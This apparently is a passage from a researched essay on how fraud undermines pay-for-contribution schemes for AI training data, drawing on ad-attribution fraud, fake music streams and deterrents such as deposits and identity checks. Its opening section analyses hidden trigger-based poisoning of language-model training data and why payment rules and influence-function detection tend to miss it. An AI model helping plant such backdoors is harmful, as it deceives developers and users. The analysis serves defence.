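The result also doesn't extend to hidden, targeted poisoning. Shapley payments like these depend on average performance, v(S). Suppose a contributor's data has a useful part C and a poisoned part H, and that H affects the model only when a rare trigger appears. If the developer's test doesn't contain the trigger, then for every group S of other contributors

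v(S + C + H) ≈ v(S + C)

The contributor therefore receives about as much as C would have earned alone. If an attacker replaces 250 of 10,000 equally valuable documents with poisoned ones, the payment falls by only about 2.5%. Even if one test question in a million contained the trigger and the model always got it wrong, the test score would fall by 0.0001 percentage points.

Average performance can reveal little about whether a model has been poisoned. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after the initial training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. More accurate attribution wouldn't solve this, because the poisoned documents have almost no effect on average performance. The developer could test for the hidden behaviour directly, but only if it knew what to look for.

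Lower payments also deter only people who want the money. Burnat and Davidson included the wrong labels as a stress test and say their payment rule can't prevent poisoning by itself. They recommend combining it with measures such as audits and legal enforcement.

### When influence gives a poisoner away

Schemes that pay for influence on individual outputs, such as generated songs, could reward an attacker directly, because they pay regardless of the output's quality. If someone triggered a backdoor, the poisoned items could influence the resulting output most, and the attacker would then receive the largest share of the payment.

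The same scores could also help the developer find the attacker. If a model produces something strange, the developer can look for the training items that influenced that output most. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that poisoned items typically have a strong influence on the outputs they affect. But in its experiments, standard influence functions failed to identify the poisoned items accurately in deep neural networks.

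Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, address one reason why these estimates can fail. An ordinary influence function assumes that removing an item leaves the Hessian (the curvature of the training error) unchanged. This is reasonable when the model has many similar items. But if an item is unusual, it may account for much of the curvature in its own direction, and removing it changes the model more than the estimate predicts. For simple models, the correction is

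rescaled influence(i) = influence(i) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the item's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's fit to item i depends on that item alone. An ordinary item with a leverage of 0.05 gains about 5%, while an unusual one with a leverage of 0.8 gets five times its original score.

To test this on poisoned data, Rubinstein and Hopkins used a model that distinguishes trucks from cars. They added a test image to the training data with the wrong label, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing the mislabelled copy would change the model's prediction for the image. The rescaled estimates came close to the real change, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. A search based on ordinary estimates could therefore miss this kind of poison.

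This detection is limited because the researchers knew which prediction to investigate, whereas a developer whose model has a hidden backdoor has no strange output to trace until someone triggers it. They also tested the method only on logistic regression and don't expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

Using the correction to calculate payments could also increase the reward for data that a cheat has altered to make it unusual, because the correction raises the scores of the most unusual items the most. A developer could instead keep the payment formula and use the rescaled scores only to choose items for inspection, starting with those that strongly influence a handful of outputs and hardly affect the rest. But rare, genuine data might show the same pattern, so someone would still have to check each item before the developer refused to pay for it.

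## How well have music and advertising services detected fake activity?

Advertisers were paying for estimated influence long before anyone proposed doing so for training data. Online shops and app makers pay websites a commission for the sales or installs they help bring about, so they need a rule for deciding who helped. The usual rule gives all the credit to the company whose ad the customer clicked last. A dishonest company can arrange to get the last click without having influenced the customer.

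### Taking credit for other people's customers

eBay's affiliate programme paid website owners for sending it customers. When a visitor clicked an eBay link on an affiliate's site, the visitor's browser received a cookie, a small file with the affiliate's ID number. If the visitor then did business on eBay within a set period, the affiliate earned a commission.

Brian Dunning, who co-owned eBay's second-largest affiliate, delivered the cookie to people who had not clicked, a trick that became known as cookie stuffing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Pleads Guilty To Defrauding ebay*, he gave away two applications that people could add to their websites, including one that mapped the visitors to a MySpace profile. Anyone who opened a page with one of these applications received the cookie but saw nothing from eBay.

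Suppose a million people open such pages, 1% of them were going to buy something on eBay anyway, and eBay pays $2 per purchase. The cheating affiliate collects $20,000 without sending eBay any customers. If some of these buyers had earlier clicked an honest affiliate's link, a last-click rule would also give the honest affiliate's commission to the cheating one.

eBay paid Dunning's company about $5.2 million between May 2006 and June 2007. For sentencing, both sides agreed that $200,000 to $400,000 of this was fraudulent, or 4% to 8%, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*. They negotiated that range because a cookie shows who gets the credit for a sale, not whether the buyer would have come anyway.

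eBay's top affiliate, Shawn Hogan, had received $28 million in commissions. A court sentenced him to five months in prison and a $25,000 fine, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*. Both men claimed that eBay had known about the practice, but they couldn't prove it. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Responds to Allegations of Convicted Affiliate Member* covers eBay's response to the claim that its own employees had helped.

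Mobile apps later offered a similar opportunity for fraud, because app makers pay for ads that lead to new installs. In click injection, an app already on the phone detects that the user is downloading another app and quickly reports a fake click on an ad for it. In click flooding, a cheat reports huge numbers of fake clicks under real users' names, and some of those users later install the app for other reasons.

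In 2018 the analytics company Kochava found such behaviour in seven apps from Cheetah Mobile and one from Kika Tech. Google removed two of the apps, a file manager and a keyboard that people had downloaded more than 250 million times, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Removed Two Popular Cheetah Mobile And Kika Tech Apps*. Cheetah blamed advertising software from other companies, but Google's investigation found the responsible code in the apps themselves. Kika called the accusations false.

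Google's main defence is a record of how each user reached its app store, which advertisers can check before they pay for an install. Kleidermacher (2018), in *Tackling ads abuse in apps and SDKs*, presented it as resistant to this kind of fraud but gave no figures. The record exposes clicks that never led to the store, but it is less effective against a web page that sends visitors there without asking, because those users do arrive from the cheat's page.

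### What happens when the ads stop

Uber says it lost tens of millions of dollars to such schemes. In one case, comparing an app's reported clicks with its number of users was enough to show that something was wrong. An advertising network reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads in a flashlight app that had only 54,735 daily users, according to the complaint described in AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*

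Uber found stronger evidence in March 2017, when it suspended the campaign. Installs credited to ads fell, but installs not credited to ads rose by almost the same number, so most of the credited users would apparently have installed the app anyway. Kevin Frisch, then Uber's head of performance marketing, later recalled cutting $100 million of a $150 million annual budget with basically no change in installs (Birmingham, in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*).

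A second lawsuit accused the advertising company Phunware of taking $17 million through click flooding and forced redirects. Phunware allegedly reported clicks from a pornographic search site as coming from the game Temple Run 2. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, two Phunware employees had investigated and concluded that most of the installs were fraudulent.

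Uber won that case because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files, according to Uber's lawyers at Reed Smith (2021). The court therefore didn't have to decide at trial how many installs were fake. Uber had earlier withdrawn its lawsuit against the agency that hired the networks.

Uber's pause also wasn't a controlled experiment, since something else could have increased installs in the same weeks. A randomised test avoids this problem by withholding the ads from a random group of people while everyone else can still see them. If the groups are the same size, then

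lift = purchases with ads − purchases without ads

share of credit not earned = 1 − lift / credited purchases

Suppose 100,000 people who can see an ad make 1,200 purchases, and another 100,000 who can't see it make 1,000. The ad caused about 200 purchases. If the last-click rule credits it with 700, about 71% of those purchases would have happened anyway.

Much of this unearned credit involves no fraud. eBay once stopped its Google search ads in some cities but not others, and found that most customers reached its site through unpaid search results instead. The result doesn't apply to every company. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a similar test by the car website Edmunds.com, which lost half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on searches for its own name.

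Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared last-click credit with the results of 2,226 randomised tests on Meta's services. They measured agreement with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than assuming the average for every campaign. In the paper's April 2026 version, last-click credit had an R² of only 0.19 for extra purchases or other conversions per dollar.

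Gordon and colleagues then trained a model to predict the test results from information about each campaign, such as its budget and last-click numbers. The model scored 0.88 on campaigns not used in training. If advertisers used it to decide whether a campaign was worth the money, they would make a different decision than they would with a real test in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click credit.

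The model needs many experiments to be accurate. Its accuracy score was 0.37 with 50 experiments, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Accuracy also fell to 0.72 for advertisers that were missing from the training data. Cheats could reduce it further, because the model relies on numbers they know how to fake, such as clicks.

TikTok uses experiments to correct the credit it gives to its own advertising. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that paid ads were consistently credited with more new users than experiments showed they had brought in. After TikTok adjusted its spending using the corrected figures, the share of unearned credit fell by about 15 percentage points, though other changes over the same period could have contributed.

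These tests are the best available check on attributed credit because they can detect excess credit whether it comes from fraud or honest mistakes. But they measure whole campaigns, and someone still has to divide the money among many websites. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes randomised tests as "too noisy and too coarse" to do this alone, so Amazon combines them with machine learning.

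### Bots that watch ads

Other fraudsters also fake the audience. The operators of Methbot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, rented more than 1,900 servers and programmed them to load web pages and play video ads. They leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and made them look like home connections. The security company White Ops, now called HUMAN, estimated in 2016 that Methbot was earning $3 million to $5 million a day. US prosecutors later said businesses had paid just over $7 million in total, about two days' income at that rate. Estimates from companies that sell fraud detection can evidently be far too high.

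The people behind 3ve, an ad-fraud scheme that investigators broke up in 2018, used malware to take over more than 1.7 million computers. This let them disguise their activity using real home internet addresses. Prosecutors said that businesses paid more than $29 million for ads nobody saw.

The US advertising industry's accreditation body, the Media Rating Council (MRC), divides invalid traffic into two levels. Lists and routine checks are enough to filter out general invalid traffic, such as visits from known data centres and from bots that identify themselves. Finding sophisticated invalid traffic, such as bots that pose as real users, like 3ve's, takes more advanced analysis and often human investigators.

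A company can apply these filters before it buys an ad or afterwards, when it calculates what it owes. DoubleVerify, one of the largest companies that sell such filters, says in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* that the MRC requires only the later check.

### An independent test of the filters

In March 2025 the research company Adalytics published an unusually large test of how well advertising services detect bots. It collected years of browsing records from three bots that crawl the web for harmless reasons, such as archiving pages, and examined the ads they had received. Since every visit came from a bot, any visit that a service classified as human was an error.

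Integral Ad Science (IAS), another large filtering company, offers websites a tool that labels each visit as human or not. According to Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, the tool labelled 17% of visits by self-declared bots as human, even though these bots had been on a standard industry list since 2013 and came from known data centres. For bots that didn't identify themselves, the figure was 77%. The tool sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and fake.

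Ads for thousands of brands reached these bots, including ads for the US Navy and for Google's own products or services. One advertiser that used DoubleVerify's tools had records showing that its ads had gone to bots that clearly identified themselves, according to AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy To Spot Bots, Says Adalytics*. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters, by contrast, consistently showed no ads to declared bots, according to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*. But Adalytics found that ads on both sites had reached bots, so the sites may have blocked only bots that declared themselves.

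DoubleVerify disputed Adalytics' report. It argued that when it misses bot views, it later removes them from the advertiser's bill. It also argued that over 90% of the report's examples came from URLScan, a security tool that does not identify itself as a bot. URLScan is therefore harder to detect than the declared bots Adalytics emphasized.

DoubleVerify also said that it had reviewed its own performance on all 115 examples and had correctly identified every ad it could check. That claim covers only 43 examples, because DoubleVerify found no sign that anyone had been using its measurement in 62 of the others, and its records were too old for the remaining ten.

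The two companies disagree most about whether advertisers paid for views by bots. Adalytics says its clients' records and invoices suggested they had, while DoubleVerify says it removes such views from the billable total. Both could be right if a seller bills from its own count and the advertiser doesn't demand a correction. For a pay-per-use scheme, the late check would be good enough only if the developer withheld payment until the check was finished.

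AdExchanger's *Adalytics* raises the question of whether filters that miss such ordinary bots also miss malicious ones. The 77% for undeclared bots suggests they might. However, these bots weren't trying to earn money, and a professional fraudster would probably try harder to look human. The test included no human visitors, so it can't show how often the tool rejects real people. DoubleVerify reports that its filter reduces ads shown to declared bots from below 1% of the total to below 0.03%, but it is the only source for those figures.

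### Public lists of sellers

Methbot's operators faked viewers and also labelled their pages as belonging to more than 5,000 well-known websites, because advertisers pay more to appear on those sites. The Financial Times found in 2017 that fraudsters were selling about £1 million of ad space a month under the newspaper's name.

That year the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies that may sell its ad space. If a company offers ad space on the Financial Times but isn't listed in the newspaper's file, buyers know to refuse. In 2019 the IAB Tech Lab added sellers.json, in which ad exchanges name the companies they pay.

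Unlike the filters, which estimate how suspicious a visit seems, these lists let a buyer look up a fact. But they work only if websites keep them accurate. In 2020 IAS described a scheme called 404bot that sold ads on nonexistent pages of real websites, taking advantage of long, neglected ads.txt files.

A seller can also give its real name and still have nothing worth buying. AdExchanger reported that researchers at DecryptAds found more than 2,100 AI-generated recipe sites with invented authors, all of which carried ads. In the earlier example, a public list could show that the news agency never allowed the website republishing its stories to license them, but the list wouldn't stop a bot from asking a chatbot questions.

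### How music services recognise fake plays

Music services keep their exact criteria secret, but the main signals are easy to work out from how the fraud is done. Account records can show that many subscribers signed up together or pay with similar cards. Device records can show that a rented server is playing music in several browser tabs at once. Virtual private networks, such as those Michael Smith used, make these links harder to spot.

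Listening patterns are harder to disguise. A bot might play music around the clock or stop every track shortly after it counts as a play. Even if each account behaves normally, a group can stand out, because 500 subscribers are unlikely to all like the same 500 unknown artists by chance. But Ghosh and colleagues showed that searching for such groups can be very difficult.

Services can also examine the recording itself, because AI music generators leave small, regular traces in the sound that people don't notice but software can find. In a 2025 paper, Deezer's researchers reported that their detector was right 99.8% of the time on test recordings, but became much less reliable when someone changed the pitch or re-encoded the file, or when the music came from a generator it hadn't been trained on.

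Even a very accurate detector of AI-generated music makes many mistakes at this scale. On its peak days in June 2026, Deezer received about 90,000 AI-generated tracks and roughly as many others. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others, Deezer would mislabel about 180 tracks by human musicians as AI-generated in a day. The detector also doesn't detect fake plays.

### Withholding royalties and charging fines

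Deezer's refusal to pay for plays it judges fraudulent protects other artists' income, but it doesn't deter cheats unless Deezer catches nearly all fake plays. A bot like Smith's could earn about $95 a month. If the account costs $10, Deezer would have to reject more than 89% of the bot's plays before it lost money. Deezer hasn't published what share of fake plays it catches, and would struggle to measure it because it can't count the ones it misses.

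Since 2024, Spotify has charged record companies and distributors a penalty of about €10 a month for each track on which at least 90% of the plays are fake. Distributors often pass this charge on to the musician. The penalty is severe for mass uploaders. Smith planned for about 2,400 plays per song each year, worth roughly $1 a month. If all those plays were on Spotify and Spotify caught one song in ten each month, the penalties would roughly equal his income.

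The €10 penalty hardly affects someone who concentrates fake plays on one song, because a million fake plays a month could earn $5,000 at half a cent each. An artist with many real fans can avoid the penalty completely by keeping fake plays below 90% of the total.

The charge gives distributors a reason to screen their customers, because a customer who fakes plays can disappear and leave the distributor with the bill. Spotify hasn't published figures on whether fake plays fell after it introduced the charge.

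### Penalties for artists who did nothing wrong

Musicians can end up with fake plays they didn't ask for. Some pay a promoter who promises new listeners and secretly uses bots. Bots may also play songs by uninvolved artists to look more natural, and anyone who wants to harm a competitor can buy fake plays for the competitor's song.

Spotify's 90% rule makes fake plays that a musician didn't arrange riskiest for unknown musicians. Suppose a song has 300 real plays in a month, worth about $1.50, and someone else adds it to a playlist that bots play 5,000 times. Now 94% of its plays are fake, so it qualifies for the €10 charge. If the same bots played a song with a million real plays, only 0.5% of its plays would be fake.

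False accusations can be common even if the detection system is good. Imagine a service with a million artists, 2% of whom cheat. Its system catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly accuses 1% of the honest artists:

cheats caught: 20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000

honest artists accused: 980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800

More than a third of the accused artists would be innocent. These numbers are invented, because neither Spotify nor Deezer seems to have published how often its fraud detection wrongly accuses someone.

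An innocent musician also has trouble appealing, because the service usually deals with the distributor and the musician may never see the evidence. An innocent person might respond with angry denials like Smith's, and distributors have little information to tell honest denials from false ones.

Services have good reason to keep their evidence of fake activity secret, because cheats adapt quickly. When DoubleVerify exposed a group of white noise apps that each took at least $225,000 a month from advertisers, their operators changed their methods overnight. An independent reviewer who could see the evidence in confidence might help honest artists without teaching cheats how to avoid detection.

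### When the detective earns money from the fraud

Many of the companies that look for fake activity also earn money from it. Music services collect subscription fees from bot accounts, and advertising companies usually earn more when they sell more ads. According to PPC Land, Google's systems served hundreds of thousands of ads for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, to bots that openly identified themselves as bots and ran in Google's own data centres.

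In November 2025 the rapper RBX sued Spotify, alleging that it had ignored large numbers of fake plays, including plays of Drake's songs. Spotify denied benefiting from fake plays. Spotify risks losing the trust of record companies, which gives a service one reason to take fraud seriously even when the bots use paid subscriptions.

Advertising networks may also know more about fake traffic than they admit. The industry analyst Eric Seufert told AdExchanger that networks can improve their traffic quality very quickly once a customer complains. In his view, Google and Facebook gained most from the alarm about fraud, because advertisers responded by moving their money to them.

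### Sharing information about cheats

Smith could keep switching distributors because each one knew little about his record with the others. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, founded in 2023, tries to solve this problem by sharing information about suspected cheats among its members, which include Spotify, Amazon Music and several large distributors. The alliance doesn't seem to have published figures on how many it has stopped.

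In September 2026 the recording industry's international federation, IFPI, launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, which concentrates on distributors. Its signatories promise to do five things, as summarised by Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*:

- verify the identity and rights of people who upload music
- check recordings for copyright infringement, false information and AI-related risks before release
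- investigate suspicious increases in plays and act against repeat offenders
- share information with other companies where the law allows it
- regularly review and improve their systems

The first and fourth commitments would have been the most useful against Smith. The campaign also argues on its website, Keep Music Sound, that streaming services and distributors have to act together.

The 24 signatories include the three major record companies, Sony, Universal and Warner, and distributors such as CD Baby, Symphonic, Ditto, RouteNote and Too Lost. Some signatories own others. Sony owns The Orchard and AWAL, Universal owns Virgin, and Warner owns ADA. Merlin and IMPALA represent independent music companies.

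Several large distributors did not sign, including DistroKid, TuneCore, UnitedMasters, Amuse and TikTok's SoundOn. DistroKid handles an estimated 30% to 40% of new music worldwide. Universal sued DistroKid in the same week over mass uploads of unauthorised AI-generated material. Some of these distributors already belong to the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, so not signing doesn't mean they do nothing about fraud.

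González (2026) points out in *La industria musical se une para combatir el fraude en el streaming* that the initiative's code is voluntary and has no compulsory audits, independent supervision or specific penalties. A cheat rejected by every signatory could still try a distributor that hasn't signed. It is also too early for evidence of the code's effect, so Houghton's claim that the initiative closes "the back door" on streaming manipulation seems premature.

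Other measures target motives for cheating other than royalties. In July 2026, IFPI (2026) announced rules for official music charts that should help exclude songs with fraudulently boosted play counts. Spotify has introduced verification badges for artists, which could make impostors easier to recognise, and excludes profiles that appear to be mainly AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*.

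### What an AI developer could see

An AI developer would have some of the signals that music and advertising services use, but how many depends on what it pays for.

| Signal | Payment for use in answers | Payment by influence on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Users' accounts and devices | Yes, for direct users | Little use, as the cheat need not be a user |
| Pattern of activity | Yes, from its own logs | Only the contributor's submissions |
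| Content | Questions and pages | The training data |
| Test without the material | Cheap: hide a page from some answers | Expensive: retrain the model |

A developer that pays publishers by use can examine the wording of users' questions, which music services don't have. A bot used to earn money for a recipe website has to keep asking questions that lead to the site's recipes. Even if it phrases each one differently, the developer can look for accounts whose questions lead to the same small publisher unusually often.

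An AI company can't treat automation as a sign of fraud. A music service can reject any play it knows came from a bot, but businesses pay AI companies to answer questions sent by software, and AI agents search the web for people. The Media Rating Council's simplest check, which filters out traffic from listed data centres and declared bots, would reject requests from many paying customers. The AI company has to judge whether anyone needed the answer, which is much harder than judging whether a person asked for it.

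A developer may also lack the records it needs. When another company builds a product on its model, the developer may see only that company's account and not the people or bots using the product. Some business customers don't let the developer keep their questions. If it releases a model that people run on their own computers, it may not see any of that use.

Paying for data according to its influence on a model removes most of these signals, because a cheat never has to use the product. The developer can check identities, compare files and look for unusual attribution scores, but it has no equivalent of a listening history to show whether anyone valued the data.

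An AI developer can still borrow randomised tests from advertising. For a chatbot that searches the web, the developer could leave a publisher's pages out of a random sample of answers and measure whether real users were less satisfied. For training data, it would have to retrain the model without random groups of items, as Deng and colleagues did with their music models. Gordon and colleagues got only a rough correction for ads from fifty experiments, and fifty training runs of a large model would cost far too much to justify for most royalty pools.

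Even good detection would not settle whom to punish. If a bot asks thousands of questions that lead to one publisher's pages, the publisher may have hired it, or a competitor may be trying to get the publisher suspended. The developer can safely refuse to pay for those questions in either case, but needs evidence of who ran the bot before withholding the publisher's other income.

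## What can a buyer of training data do besides detection?

A developer that catches only a few cheats can still deter the others if getting caught costs enough. Suppose that cheating raises a contributor's payment by g and that the developer catches it with probability p. A contributor who gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, cheating fails to pay when

p × F ≥ (1 − p) × g

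In the earlier example of a shared pool, website B raised its payment by 200 with fake retrievals. If the developer catches one cheat in five, the penalty has to be at least 0.8 × 200 / 0.2 = 800. The minimum falls to 200 if it catches one in two and rises to 3,800 if it catches one in twenty.

*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys the same kind of calculation for fines. Its basic rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which would be 1,000 here because B's fakes take 200 from the other contributors. This fine is higher because the offender in their model keeps the gain after paying it. They also describe the economist Gary Becker's argument that an authority can save money by checking less and fining more, as long as the average fine per offence stays the same.

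A developer can't take this advice very far, because it will sometimes punish honest contributors. If each of them has a chance q of a wrongful penalty, the condition becomes

F ≥ (1 − p) × g / (p − q)

With a q of 1%, the penalty has to rise to 842, and each honest contributor loses about 8 on average every time the developer runs its check. A news agency could absorb that loss, but a photographer who earns 5 would do better to leave. Polinsky and Shavell point out both that mistakes weaken deterrence and that wrongful penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

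### Deposits, delayed payment and clawback

The developer must also be able to collect the penalty. A cheat who signs up under a false name and withdraws the money every week can abandon the account. For this person F is zero, so cheating pays unless the developer catches it every time.

The developer can ask each contributor for a deposit and keep the money if it finds fraud. It can also delay payment to allow more time to find fraud. The two measures work well together. Suppose the developer checks an account once a month and has a 20% chance of catching a cheat each time. The table shows the deposit needed to deter fraud that would bring a one-off gain of 200.

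| Months before payment | Chance of catching the cheat | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 800 |
| 3 | 49% | 210 |
| 6 | 74% | 71 |
| 12 | 93% | 15 |

These figures are optimistic because a disguise that fools the developer at first will often still fool it months later. Delaying payment also can't make cheating through a free account unprofitable unless the developer requires a deposit, since without one the cheat can at worst earn nothing.

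Both measures are hardest on small contributors. Few people would deposit 800 to earn 20 a month, and a freelance illustrator may not be able to wait a year for the money. A developer could build up the deposit from a contributor's earnings and limit how much a new account can make. With a 20% chance of detection, for example, a deposit of 50 deters manipulation that would gain up to 12.50.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this kind of probation for newcomers. In its model, people meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points instead of 1 and can then return under a new name. Established members can discourage this by taking advantage of every newcomer, who then gets −1 instead of 1. A cheater who returns under a new name therefore gives up 2 points, which is more than the 1 extra point gained by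 cheating.

The unfairness to honest newcomers is hard to avoid. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if new names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one. Entry fees would let members trust newcomers but would exclude people who expect to gain little from joining.

Clawback lets a developer take back money it has already paid a contributor. It suits harm that takes a long time to appear, such as a backdoor that nobody triggers until years after the sale. But it works only if the developer can find the contributor and the contributor still has the money. Michael Smith agreed to forfeit $8 million in 2026, nine years after he began his streaming fraud, and that took a criminal case. Honest contributors also need to know when they can safely spend their earnings, so a fair clause would set a time limit and require evidence.

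Some real schemes hold payments only briefly. ElevenLabs sells AI-generated speech and pays people when its customers use clones of their voices. In its *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), the company promises reasonable efforts to pay every week. The addendum has no deposit or clawback clause, though the company's general terms also apply.

ElevenLabs does more to limit what a cheat could earn. A voice earns nothing when free users generate speech with it, so a bot on a free account would be useless. For paying customers, the reward depends partly on how much that type of customer pays per character. In conversations with AI agents, a voice earns at most $0.01 a minute. As with the cap on payouts per user, contributors who pay to use their own voices lose money as long as the use costs more than it earns. The drawback is that honest contributors also receive nothing for free use.

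### Checking who is behind an account

A developer needs deposits less if nobody can open a second account. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why a computer network can't ensure this by itself. Without a trusted authority, the holders of two accounts can directly prove that they are different people only by doing something together that one person couldn't do alone.

Suppose opening an account requires solving a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for an hour. A cheat who rents 100 times the laptop's computing power can open 100 accounts in that hour. Unless the developer tests every account at the same time, the cheat can use the same machines to open another 100 in the next hour. References from existing contributors have a similar weakness. If three references are enough to join, a cheat who already has three accounts can vouch for as many others as they like.

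Douceur concluded that a large network can't rule out sybils unless it has a trusted authority or makes unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. This is less of a problem for a developer than for the decentralised networks Douceur had in mind, because a developer can check identities itself or hire a company to do it. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice someone has to do the checking manually or in person, which can be expensive. It adds that the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

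People can also sell genuine identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market on Facebook for verified accounts on platforms that pay people to do AI training tasks. Workers in countries such as India and the Philippines buy accounts registered in Europe or the US, which pay more. Some account owners hire a worker to use the account and split the wage. An identity check therefore makes a second account more expensive but not impossible to get, which still limits how many accounts are worth opening.

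ElevenLabs requires contributors to clone their own voices, unaltered, and to have an account with the payment company Stripe. Contributors must also pass a check called Voice Captcha and a manual review, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Voice Actor Payouts feature*. A voice is a scarce resource in Douceur's sense, since most people have only one, but a cheat with a good enough speech generator might be able to create an unlimited number of them.

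Kled is an app that buys photos and other personal data for AI training. Its *Account Bans and Suspensions* allows one account per person and forbids uploading the same material from several accounts or submitting other people's work. Its *Trust Center* describes a 14-stage check that rejects AI-generated, duplicate and scraped uploads.

On 4 May 2026, Kled withdrew its AI-training app from Nigeria and blocked all Nigerian internet addresses (MEXC, *Kled pulled its AI-training app from Nigeria*, 2026). Its founder, Avi Patel, blamed a fraud rate of about 95% but didn't explain how Kled had measured it. Another article on MEXC's site reported that 94.2% of a sample of 10 million uploads were fraudulent, including blank screens, plagiarised photos and AI-generated images.

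Even if that figure is right, about 580,000 of the uploads in the sample were legitimate. The figure also describes uploads rather than people, so a small number of very active cheats could have produced most of the fraud. The ban shut out all 25,000 Nigerian users, some of whom worried about unpaid balances and the government IDs they had given Kled to verify their identities.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to limit each person to one account while collecting less personal information. An independent organisation would check each person's identity and issue a single permanent pseudonym for each community. A developer could ban a pseudonym without ever learning its owner's name, and the owner couldn't get another. Paying people anonymously is harder, since banks and tax authorities usually ask for a name. People could also still sell or rent out their pseudonyms.

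### Intermediaries and records of origin

A developer can avoid checking thousands of people by buying only through organisations that represent them, such as royalty societies, publishers and music distributors. These organisations usually have a reputation to protect and enough money to pay a penalty. Spotify, for example, charges distributors for fake plays.

Polinsky and Shavell apply the same reasoning to companies and their employees or subcontractors. If a company expects to pay for all the harm these workers cause, it has good reason to supervise them. For training data, this works only if the intermediary faces consequences for passing on bad material. Smith's distributors lost little by accepting him. Small contributors pay for the arrangement through commissions, and an intermediary that fears penalties may turn away anyone without a track record.

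Records of origin can help a developer decide who should be paid for material that several contributors submit. These records might include original camera files, drafts, publication dates or contracts with the people who did the work. Some payment rules rely on them directly. Burnat and Davidson discuss one called the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, which accounts for which items were derived from others. But the rule does not verify this information, so a cheat who can forge it can also change the payments.

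Honest people don't always have good records, especially for old work. Records can also reveal private information. A camera file, for example, may contain the time and place of a photo. A developer could let an outside auditor inspect the records and report only whether the claim of ownership seems sound.

### Keeping the test secret

Payment by influence often depends on how well a model does on a test, so a contributor who knows the test can tailor data to it. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) warn that a biased test set may encourage contributors to bias their data in the same direction, which makes the data less useful for anything else. For example, if most of the test questions are about US law, a legal publisher has a reason to leave out its Canadian cases.

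Even if the developer keeps the test secret, the payments will gradually reveal its contents. A contributor who submits one batch per topic and receives a score for each will soon learn which topics the test covers. To prevent this, the developer can replace some questions every round and tell contributors only their total for the quarter. Less frequent feedback also makes it harder for contributors to learn which changes raise their scores.

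As with Google's secret formula, honest contributors can't check their payments if the test is secret, and they can't learn what data the developer needs. Secrecy also makes it easier for the developer to choose a test that favours its own material. To address this, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test before it receives the data, then show the test to an auditor after it has paid. The auditor could then check that the questions hadn't changed.

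Rounding scores down hides information too. If a contributor earns 100 for every full 100 points, raising a score from 150 to 165 earns nothing extra, and the contributor can't tell whether the manipulation worked. But at 199 points, one more point is worth 100, which creates the same temptation as the last paid place under top-k compensation. The developer could move the boundaries at random, but then a higher score would again earn more on average. Rounding down also leaves the smallest contributors, who score below 100, with nothing.

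A cap on each contributor's income directly limits the gain from faking. If nobody could receive more than 650 from the shared pool, B's fakes would earn only 50, and a penalty of 200 would be enough to deter B, rather than 800. The cap would also reduce the income of honest contributors whose material is very popular. And it would give B a reason to open a second account, so it needs identity checks alongside it.

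### Paying more for honest data

Some researchers have designed payment schemes in which honest data earns the most, even if the developer has no test of its own. The developer compares each contributor's data with everyone else's. If the others are honest, a contributor can match them best by being honest too.

Chen, Shen and Zheng's version pays contributors according to how much their data reveals about the others' data. Suppose several hospitals have data on whether a treatment works. Let θ stand for the two possible answers, and let D₁ and D₂ be one hospital's data and everyone else's. The measure of agreement is

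agreement = Σ p(θ | D₁) × p(θ | D₂) / p(θ)

where p(θ) is the probability of each answer before anyone sees the data, and the other terms are the probabilities after seeing D₁ or D₂. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, and that each set of data raises the chance that the treatment works to 80%. The agreement is then (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.36. If the hospital reversed its results, it would fall to 0.64. Data that says nothing about the treatment would score 1.

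The researchers proved that, if everyone else is honest, no contributor can expect to earn more by lying. For some types of data, they also proved that a contributor earns strictly less by submitting data that leads to the wrong conclusion. But the developer needs an accepted statistical model of how the data arises, and the datasets must have nothing in common except the facts the developer wants to learn. A copied dataset would break this assumption. Contributors also need verified identities, because a cheat with several accounts could make the data from those accounts agree.

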